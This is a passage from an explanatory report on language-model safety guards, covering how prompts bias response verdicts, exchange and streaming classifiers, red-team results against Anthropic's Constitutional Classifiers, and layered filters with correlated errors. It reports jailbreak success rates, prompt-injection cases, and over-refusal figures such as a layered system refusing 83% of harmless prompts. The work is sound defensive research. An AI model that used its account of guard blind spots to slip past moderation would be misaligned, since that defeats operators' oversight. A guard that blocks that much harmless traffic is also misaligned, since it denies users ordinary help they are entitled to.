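Other cues affect guards in the same way, such as the refusal wording that Feng and colleagues studied, or even a single word. When Liu and colleagues replaced a blank prompt with the word "unsafe", Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 90.5% to 53.1%. WildGuard's fell only from 99.5% to 92.0%, so this cue affects it much less than a harmful prompt does.

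### How much the prompt should count

A shortcut and a sensible use of evidence can look the same from outside. Bayes' rule separates the two sources of evidence. If "unsafe" and "safe" refer to the response, then:

log [p(unsafe | X, R) / p(safe | X, R)] = log [p(R | X, unsafe) / p(R | X, safe)] + log [p(unsafe | X) / p(safe | X)]

The term with R on the left of the bar measures how well each label explains the words of the response. The last term is the prediction from the prompt alone. An ideal judge would use both. The last term is constant for any one prompt, so it in effect lowers the threshold for a harmful verdict after harmful prompts and raises it after innocent ones. The results of the hidden-prompt test roughly match this.

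How much the prompt should sway the verdict depends on how often the response model complies. Two studies measured this. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses human labels for 1,250 exchanges with GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, with content filters off. The labels cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers about 6,000 prompts sent to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with a language model labelling the 41,944 usable exchanges. The percentages below are calculated from the studies' published totals.

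| Exchanges | Harmful responses after harmful prompts | Harmful responses after other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-SafeguardBench, general subset | 71% | 0.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | 13% | 8% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 7% | Under 0.5% |

In the exchanges that Hu and colleagues collected, the prompt is almost useless for judging whether the response is harmful. If a guard flagged every response to a harmful prompt, only 12.8% of its flags would be correct, and it would still miss 32 of the 141 harmful responses. Of those 32, 29 were at the lowest harmful level and none were at the highest. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level of severity, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

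Mishra and colleagues stress that their prompt and response labels agree on only 50.46% of exchanges, barely more than chance. The figure is correct but a little misleading, because about half the prompts are labelled malicious and nearly all the responses are safe, so agreement can't be much higher than 50%. Nearly all the harmful responses did follow malicious prompts, partly because the researchers count a response as harmful only if it complies with a malicious intent. Also, more than 80% of their malicious prompts are prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions and don't necessarily ask for anything dangerous.

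Even with those caveats, the same kind of prompt can have a 71% chance of getting a harmful response in one set and a 7% chance in another. A guard learns how much weight to give the prompt from its training data, then applies that weighting to whatever response model a product uses. If that model refuses more often than the models in the training data did, the guard will overestimate the chance that its answers are harmful.

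A guard can legitimately use the prompt as evidence when the response is ambiguous and the weight given to the prompt suits the product. When the response is plainly a refusal or plainly harmless, the verdict should not change with the prompt. The swapped-prompt test suggests that many guards get this wrong, though it is unclear what share of the test's responses were ambiguous.

### How LLaDA-Guard scores a response

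LLaDA-Guard scores a response R to a prompt X as s = log p(R | X, unsafe) − log p(R | X, safe), the part of Bayes' rule that comes from the response's words. Lek and colleagues treat the two labels as equally likely before seeing the response, which drops the term for what the prompt predicts about the label. The verdict therefore has to come from the words of the response rather than from the prompt alone.

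LLaDA-Guard can calculate this because it is built on a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. To judge a response, it works as follows:

1. Add the label "unsafe" to the exchange, as if it were already known.
2. Hide 15% of the tokens in the response, chosen at random. Leave the prompt, the label and the rest of the response visible.
3. Find the log-probability that the model gives to each hidden token. Add these up, then multiply by the length of the response and divide by the number of hidden tokens, to estimate the total for the whole response.
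4. Do this for three random selections of tokens and average the results.
5. Repeat the process with the label "safe", and subtract that result from the one for "unsafe". If the difference is positive, the verdict is unsafe.

Here is an invented example with one selection. The response has 20 tokens and the guard hides three of them.

| Hidden token | Probability given "unsafe" | Probability given "safe" | Difference in logs |
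|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.105 |
| Second | 0.44 | 0.40 | +0.095 |
| Third | 0.72 | 0.80 | −0.105 |

The differences add up to −0.115. Scaling from three tokens to 20 gives s = −0.115 × 20/3, or about −0.77. This converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(0.77)), or about 0.32, so the verdict is safe.

A judge who also used the prompt would add the missing term. If 71% of responses to prompts like this one were harmful, the term would be log(0.71/0.29), or about 0.9, which would bring the total slightly above zero and raise the probability of "unsafe" to about 0.53. If only 7% were harmful, the term would be about −2.6 and the probability would fall to 0.03. The same response would get opposite verdicts, each reasonable for the model that produced the response. LLaDA-Guard's 0.32 is a compromise that doesn't require knowing the compliance rate.

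Swapping the prompt still increases LLaDA-Guard's flags by 6 points. The prompt is visible to the model while it fills in the response, so it can affect the probability the model gives each word under each label. Training may encourage this too. One of the two losses Lek and colleagues use rewards the correct verdict, so it could teach the model to give almost any response a higher probability under "unsafe" when the prompt is harmful. The other rewards predicting the response's words well under the true label, and this shortcut doesn't help with that.

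LLaDA-Guard does much better than WildGuard or Qwen3Guard on the swapped-prompt test, but it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the scoring method, because the guards also differ in their base models and training data. The ideal comparison would be with the version of LLaDA-Guard that predicts the label directly, but the test results don't include it.

The method also needs more computing power. An ordinary guard processes the exchange once to score its label, while LLaDA-Guard, with three selections and two labels, processes six versions. These can run in parallel, but Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation could be a problem for services that moderate a lot of text.

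### Other remedies

The prompt had almost no influence on NemoGuard's and ShieldGemma's verdicts on responses, and Lek and colleagues attribute this to the guards' separate templates for judging prompts and responses. Separate templates would be a much easier fix than a new kind of model. But the explanation is uncertain, because Llama Guard also uses different instructions for the two tasks, and the prompt still influences its verdicts a fair amount. NVIDIA developed NemoGuard with the methods of Aegis 2.0, which include training on thousands of safe responses to harmful prompts, so its training data may matter more than its template. Testing one guard with both separate and shared templates would help settle this.

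Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on exchanges from their seven models, in which most malicious prompts got safe responses. They then tested each classifier with and without the response. Of the test exchanges, 3.6% are harmful, so random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.036.

| Guard | Prompt only, before | Prompt only, after | With response, before | With response, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
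| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.037 | 0.052 | 0.252 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.041 | 0.379 | 0.615 | 0.685 |

Llama Guard 3 improved greatly, with its precision at the chosen threshold rising from 0.17 to 0.75. Nearly all of the improvement depends on having the response. Some of it must come from learning the labelling model's definition of harm, because the same model labelled the training and test exchanges.

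Fine-tuning may not stop a guard from relying on the prompt. It made WildGuard much better at predicting the outcome from the prompt alone, and the other three classifiers ended up with prompt-only scores between 0.44 and 0.51. In these data, some prompts are more likely than others to get a harmful answer, so training still rewards the use of the prompt. The guard learns a weighting that suits these seven response models, and that weighting would need checking again for a different model.

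Llama Guard 3's low score without a response also doesn't prove that the prompt has no effect on its verdict when it is given both. The model could combine the two in a way that makes it too likely to flag the response. The swapped-prompt test would be a better check for this.

Another approach is to address the problem when labelling the training data. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers moderation in specialised fields, uses a labelling instruction to focus only on the response and consult the prompt only when absolutely necessary. The instruction includes worked examples of mismatched pairs, such as an insulting reply to an innocent question. This should reduce labelling errors caused by the prompt, but the correlation between prompt and response labels would remain even if every label were correct.

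Matched training examples address the correlation itself. For each kind of harmful prompt in its training data, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) adds a harmless one with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, so that alarming words no longer predict the label. Its smaller model wrongly flags an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts across seven test sets. HaloGuard classifies only prompts, so this result is not direct evidence about responses. An equivalent for responses would pair the same answer with different prompts, much as the swapped-prompt test does, and include both harmful and safe answers.

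Feng and colleagues report that they could suppress the refusal shortcut in already trained guards with little loss of ordinary performance. A similar method might reduce the prompt's influence, but this is harder than correcting for a few stock phrases because some of that influence is useful.

Contextual calibration, which corrects a guard's probabilities using a blank input, is a poor fit for this problem because a single correction can't cancel a bias that changes with the prompt. For responses, Liu and colleagues blank the whole exchange. Llama Guard 3 strongly favours "safe" on that input, so the correction makes it flag more. But when only the response is blank, it favours "unsafe" after unsafe prompts, and the correction increases that bias.

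A better baseline would be the same prompt with a blank response. Dividing by the guard's probabilities for that input would cancel much of what the guard predicts from the prompt alone, which is close to what LLaDA-Guard does by design. But it would double the number of inputs to process, and a blank response may be too unusual to give a reliable baseline.

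## Checking before, during and after the answer is written

An operator has to choose a guard model and decide where in the system it checks text. A guard can classify completed exchanges very accurately but still act too late, because the user may already have read the answer. The table compares the main options.

| Arrangement | What the guard reads | When it can act | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
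| Prompt only | The prompt | Before the answer starts | One check before the first word | Lowest |
| Output only | The response by itself | During the answer or at the end | Repeated checks, or a wait at the end | Grows with the length of the answer |
| Both, separately | The prompt, then the response by itself | Before, during and after | Both of the above | The cost of two guards |
| Exchange classifier | The prompt, then the response in the context of the prompt | Before, during and after | Similar to two separate guards | One guard, but it has to be good enough for both tasks |

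If a system uses only a prompt guard, the answers to the prompts it passes go unchecked. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first built a system that protected the response model only when a classifier flagged the prompt. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and applied the protection to every request.

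A guard that reads only the user's message also misses text from other sources. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with assumed detection rates. If a retrieved document contains a malicious instruction, the attack succeeds 80% of the time against the response model alone. Adding an input classifier lowers this only to 76%, because the classifier never sees the document, while an output filter lowers it to 42%.

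### One classifier for the whole exchange

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for an exchange classifier. Its Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous generation had an input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, and a smaller classifier that read only the output. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the input classifier could miss harmful requests that became recognisable only after the model had started to answer, and that the output classifier could miss harmful answers that looked innocent without the prompt.

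Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It judges the prompt first, then judges the response alongside the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes. The system stores its earlier calculations so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole exchange for each batch. They reused their input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair because a Haiku-sized model now read the outputs too.

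To test robustness, red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and its answers scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals per 10,000 production queries |
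|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 7.3 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The exchange classifier did better than the old pair on both robustness and refusals, but the robustness result is weak evidence by itself. At the old rate, red-teamers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so the two they found could easily be luck. The last three systems, which judge the response in context, together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence, although the later systems also used newer models and the red-teamers worked under different bounty terms.

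The two-stage cascade reduced the compute needed. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which takes roughly three times as much compute to run. The cascade therefore uses 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The first stage only escalates exchanges and never refuses them, so it can raise many false alarms without users noticing. However, most of the saving in the table came from updating the second-stage classifier. That update would have cut compute by a factor of 3 without a cascade, compared with 5.4 for the full system.

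In the production system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the response model's internal activations. The model calculates these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. This method requires access to the model's activations, which most companies that buy access to a closed model don't have.

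Anthropic ran the production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with a rate of 0.38% in the original 2025 work. The newer implementation of the old design refused only 0.073%, so changing the design accounts for only a small part of the drop from 0.38%. These classifiers also cover a narrow topic, and a guard for every kind of harm would probably refuse more queries.

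In about 1,736 hours of testing, red-teamers found no method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the production system. They hadn't found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort.

### Judging an unfinished answer

Most chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it. A guard for such a product has to estimate p(Y | X, r₁, …, rₜ), the probability of harm given the prompt and the first t tokens of the response. *FreoStream* (2026) describes such a guard as deciding at every token whether to continue or block. Because the guard has only part of the answer, it blocks some sensitive but harmless answers and misses some harmful ones. For example, a warning about which cleaning products never to mix could begin much like a dangerous answer.

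Qwen3Guard-Stream has an extra component that labels each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe. An ordinary guard can do a similar job by re-reading the text every few tokens, but this takes much more computing. *SentGuard* (2026) instead checks complete sentences while the model writes the next ones, and releases only the text it has checked. It catches 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences. Its false-positive rate is 7.4%, about one harmless case in 13, which would be too high for most products.

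More checks create more chances for a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless text and the errors are independent, 25 checks will interrupt 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, of harmless answers. Consecutive checks cover mostly the same text, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold that works well for finished answers may still be too low for checking an answer as it streams.

Training is also harder, because most datasets label only the finished response. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful. If a probe learns to predict the final label from every token, it will give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss at each token by the probe's own score z(t):

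w(t) = exp(z(t) / τ) / Σ exp(z(k) / τ)

The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are, and the sum runs over every scored position k. With τ = 1 and scores of −4, −3 and 3 at three positions, the weights are 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%. The probe can therefore rate the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident alarm, which makes sense when one alarm ends the answer. Averaging the scores over 16 tokens also prevents one odd token from triggering a refusal.

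Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, gradually refine the labels during training to estimate where the harm begins. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) introduces StreamGuard, a guard trained on several sampled continuations of each partial answer to predict how harmful the continuation is likely to be. The 8-billion-parameter version has an average F1 of 81.9 on streamed responses, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode.

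Judging unfinished text seems to lower accuracy only a little. The full-text version of Qwen3Guard averages 83.6 on responses in strict mode, about 3 points more than the streaming version, although the two averages may cover different test sets. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also describes the loss as modest.

### The time of the first alarm

A user sees far less of a harmful answer when a guard stops it after 10 tokens instead of 200, but a test on finished text gives both guards the same score. *AERIC* (2026) measures this difference by reporting the share of responses flagged within the first 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens.

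AERIC is also the name of the monitor that the paper introduces. Like Anthropic's probe, it reads the response model's activations. It combines three scores: whether harm is likely to begin within 16 tokens, whether the response looks supportive or cautious, and how far it has moved from safe answers to similar prompts. The combined score g(t) feeds a running average:

m(t) = 0.3 × g(t) + 0.7 × m(t − 1)

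The alarm goes off when the smoothed average, m(t), reaches a threshold, which was 1.39 for one of the response models, Qwen3-8B. The average starts at zero, and a single score of 2 raises it only to 0.6. If every score is 2, the average passes the threshold at the fourth token. The smoothing prevents some false alarms but delays detection by a few tokens.

The table compares AERIC with three guards. WildGuard and ShieldGemma re-read the text every eight tokens in the early-alarm and delay tests. AUROC is the probability that a guard gives a random harmful response a higher score than a random harmless one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

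| Monitor | AUROC on finished responses | Alarm within 8 tokens | Alarm within 64 tokens | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERIC | 0.714 | 57.5% | 64.4% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 0.683 | 4.7% | 10.6% | 79% |
| WildGuard | 0.686 | 13.1% | 14.4% | 217% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.490 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 159% |

The AUROC figures come from DiaSafety, a test set of conversations in which the harm is often implicit. AERIC leads by only 3 points there, and the confidence intervals overlap. The alarm figures come from Qwen3-8B's answers to 320 harmful requests. AERIC raised an early alarm on these answers six times as often as Qwen3Guard-Stream. ShieldGemma did no better than chance on the finished conversations, yet it raised more alarms within 64 tokens than WildGuard or Qwen3Guard-Stream.

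This shows that the two measures can disagree, but it is weak evidence that AERIC is the better monitor. Only AERIC had a tuned threshold, chosen to flag up to 10% of safe text in the calibration data, while the other guards used their default decisions. Every request in the alarm test was harmful, so false alarms couldn't count against any monitor. The response model also had instructions not to refuse.

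Nearly 90% of AERIC's alarms came within the first eight tokens, when the model had written almost nothing. Many of them were probably reactions to the prompt, which also influences ordinary guards. When a Gemma model wrote the responses, AERIC's lead over the next-best guard at 64 tokens shrank from 43 points to 9.

The difference in delay is more convincing. On a single graphics processor, Qwen3-8B took an average of 1.16 seconds to write up to 64 tokens. AERIC added about 0.03 seconds, Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.9 and WildGuard 2.5. An operator could hide some of this delay by running the guard in parallel on separate hardware, but would still pay for the computing.

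### Checking the reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, a guard can check the reasoning before the answer begins. Since guards trained on answers do poorly on reasoning traces, Li and colleagues trained ReasoningShield on 7,000 labelled traces. The 3-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 91.8 on their test set, about 36 points above Llama Guard 4 and 16 above GPT-4o. Part of that lead must come from learning the team's own definition of harm. If the answer is safe, whether a harmful trace matters depends on whether users can read the trace.

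### What an output check adds

The clearest way to measure the value of an output check is to add one to a system that already has an input check, then count the harmful requests the system lets through and the harmless ones it blocks. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) did this early on in *NeMo Guardrails*, using 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for controlling chatbots. Its input check used a language model to judge whether the prompt would make a model misbehave, and its output check used one to judge whether the response, shown without the prompt, was legal, ethical and harmless.

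In 2026, Bayoumi and colleagues ran a similar test with 300 harmful requests and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest. To moderate the prompts, they marked the user's text as data and reminded the model of its safety obligations, without using a classifier. To moderate the outputs, they had the response model re-read its own answer in a fresh context.

| Response model | Harmful let through: no checks | Input side only | Both | Harmless refused: no checks | Input side only | Both |
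|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (2023) | 76% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2026) | 34% | 18% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | 22% | 6% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 26% |

The output check removed about three quarters of the remaining failures in the 2023 test, about half on Qwen and a third on Llama. The number of extra refusals also varied. On Llama, the output check accounted for only 4 of the 64 safe prompts that the system refused, and the input side caused most of the refusals. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than XSTest's prompts produce.

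These figures are for one attempt per harmful request. When Bayoumi and colleagues let an automated attacker try up to ten times, the share of requests that succeeded against both layers rose to 45% on Qwen and 12% on Llama, compared with 74% and 48% without any defence. An output check that relies on the response model's own judgment is limited by how well that model recognises harm.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that its input stage detected 93.1% of adversarial prompts sent to one model, and that adding the output stage raised this only to 93.9%. This small gain may understate how well the output stage works, because the response model could have refused many of the prompts that the input stage missed, and a good output check should pass those refusals. The paper therefore runs a separate test on prompts that get past the input stage and draw unsafe answers, which is a fairer measure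 of the output stage.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared many combinations of guards against five kinds of attack on two older models. Two input guards reduced the attacks' success rate by 82.3%, and two output guards by 83.7%. Using all four reduced it by 94.6% and added about half a second per answer. But three input guards, the third being WildGuard, reduced it by 94.2% with no output check. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adding another good guard, whether it checks prompts or outputs.

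WildGuard alone reduced attack success by 79.9% when it checked prompts and by 70.8% when it checked completed exchanges. The prompt check also lowered the response model's helpfulness score on ordinary requests more, by 9.6% compared with 6.8% for the output check. WildGuard may simply have been stricter on prompts, which would fit its tendency to miss harmful responses. The result therefore may not contradict the argument that a completed exchange is better evidence than a prompt.

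Luo and Han also tried their combinations on newer models. With the four guards, GPT-5.4-mini refused 8.0% of XSTest's safe prompts and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 7.2%. Neither refused any without guards. With a cheaper pair of input guards, only 1.2% of safe prompts failed on each model. This pair reduced attack success by nearly as much as the four guards on the GPT model (90.4% versus 92.3%), but by much less on the Gemini model (84.8% versus 96.1%).

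### When two filters make the same mistakes

If one filter misses 10% of harmful requests and a second also misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 1% get past both. This is correct only if the errors are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each filter misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

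p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The same formula gives the share of harmless requests that both filters wrongly block. If either filter can block a request, the share of harmless requests blocked is the sum of the two false-positive rates minus this overlap. In the table, each filter misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones.

| Correlation of errors | Harmful requests that pass both | Harmless requests blocked by at least one |
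|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% |

A correlation of just 0.3 nearly quadruples the number of harmful requests that get through. It also slightly reduces total false alarms, because the filters more often block the same harmless requests. At a correlation of 1, the second filter adds cost without blocking any more requests.

If the input and output guards in Luo and Han's test had made independent errors, together they would have reduced attack success by about 97%. The actual reduction was 94.6%, which left 5.4% of the original attack success instead of 2.9%. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 between the guards' errors, but the estimate is rough because the figures are averages over different attacks and models. The two guards therefore complement each other fairly well.

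Filters that work the same way may miss more of the same requests. When Bayoumi and colleagues tested their two input-side defences separately against the persistent attacker on Qwen, 73% of the requests that got past one also got past the other. Combining the two was only about 2 points better than using the stronger one alone in the single-attempt test, whereas the output check gained almost 9 points.

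Some of the correlation comes from the requests, since a response model answers some harmful requests more readily than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on an undefended model, and successes in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards they tested had a correlation clearly higher than that. These correlations can't be used directly in the formula, because the attacker tailored its prompts to each safeguard, whereas the formula assumes that both filters see the same prompt.

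The combined false alarm rate can also be higher than the formula predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from the individual layers that their seven-layer system would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some layers change the prompt, so later layers receive different text than they did when tested alone. The test included many prompts that resemble harmful ones, but a rate this high on ordinary requests would make the system unusable.

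Even a small increase in the false alarm rate can affect many users, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a product gets a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and its operator adds the second filter from the table at a correlation of 0.3. This cuts the number of harmful requests that get through from 100 to 37, but it also blocks about 13,700 more harmless requests, or more than 200 for each additional harmful one caught.

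An operator can avoid this by blocking a request only when both filters flag it. At the same correlation, the filters would block only 0.6% of harmless requests but miss 16.3% of harmful ones. Anthropic's cascade limits those misses by setting the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and uses the second stage to clear the false alarms.

The production system averages the scores of its two classifiers for escalated exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, at the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations.
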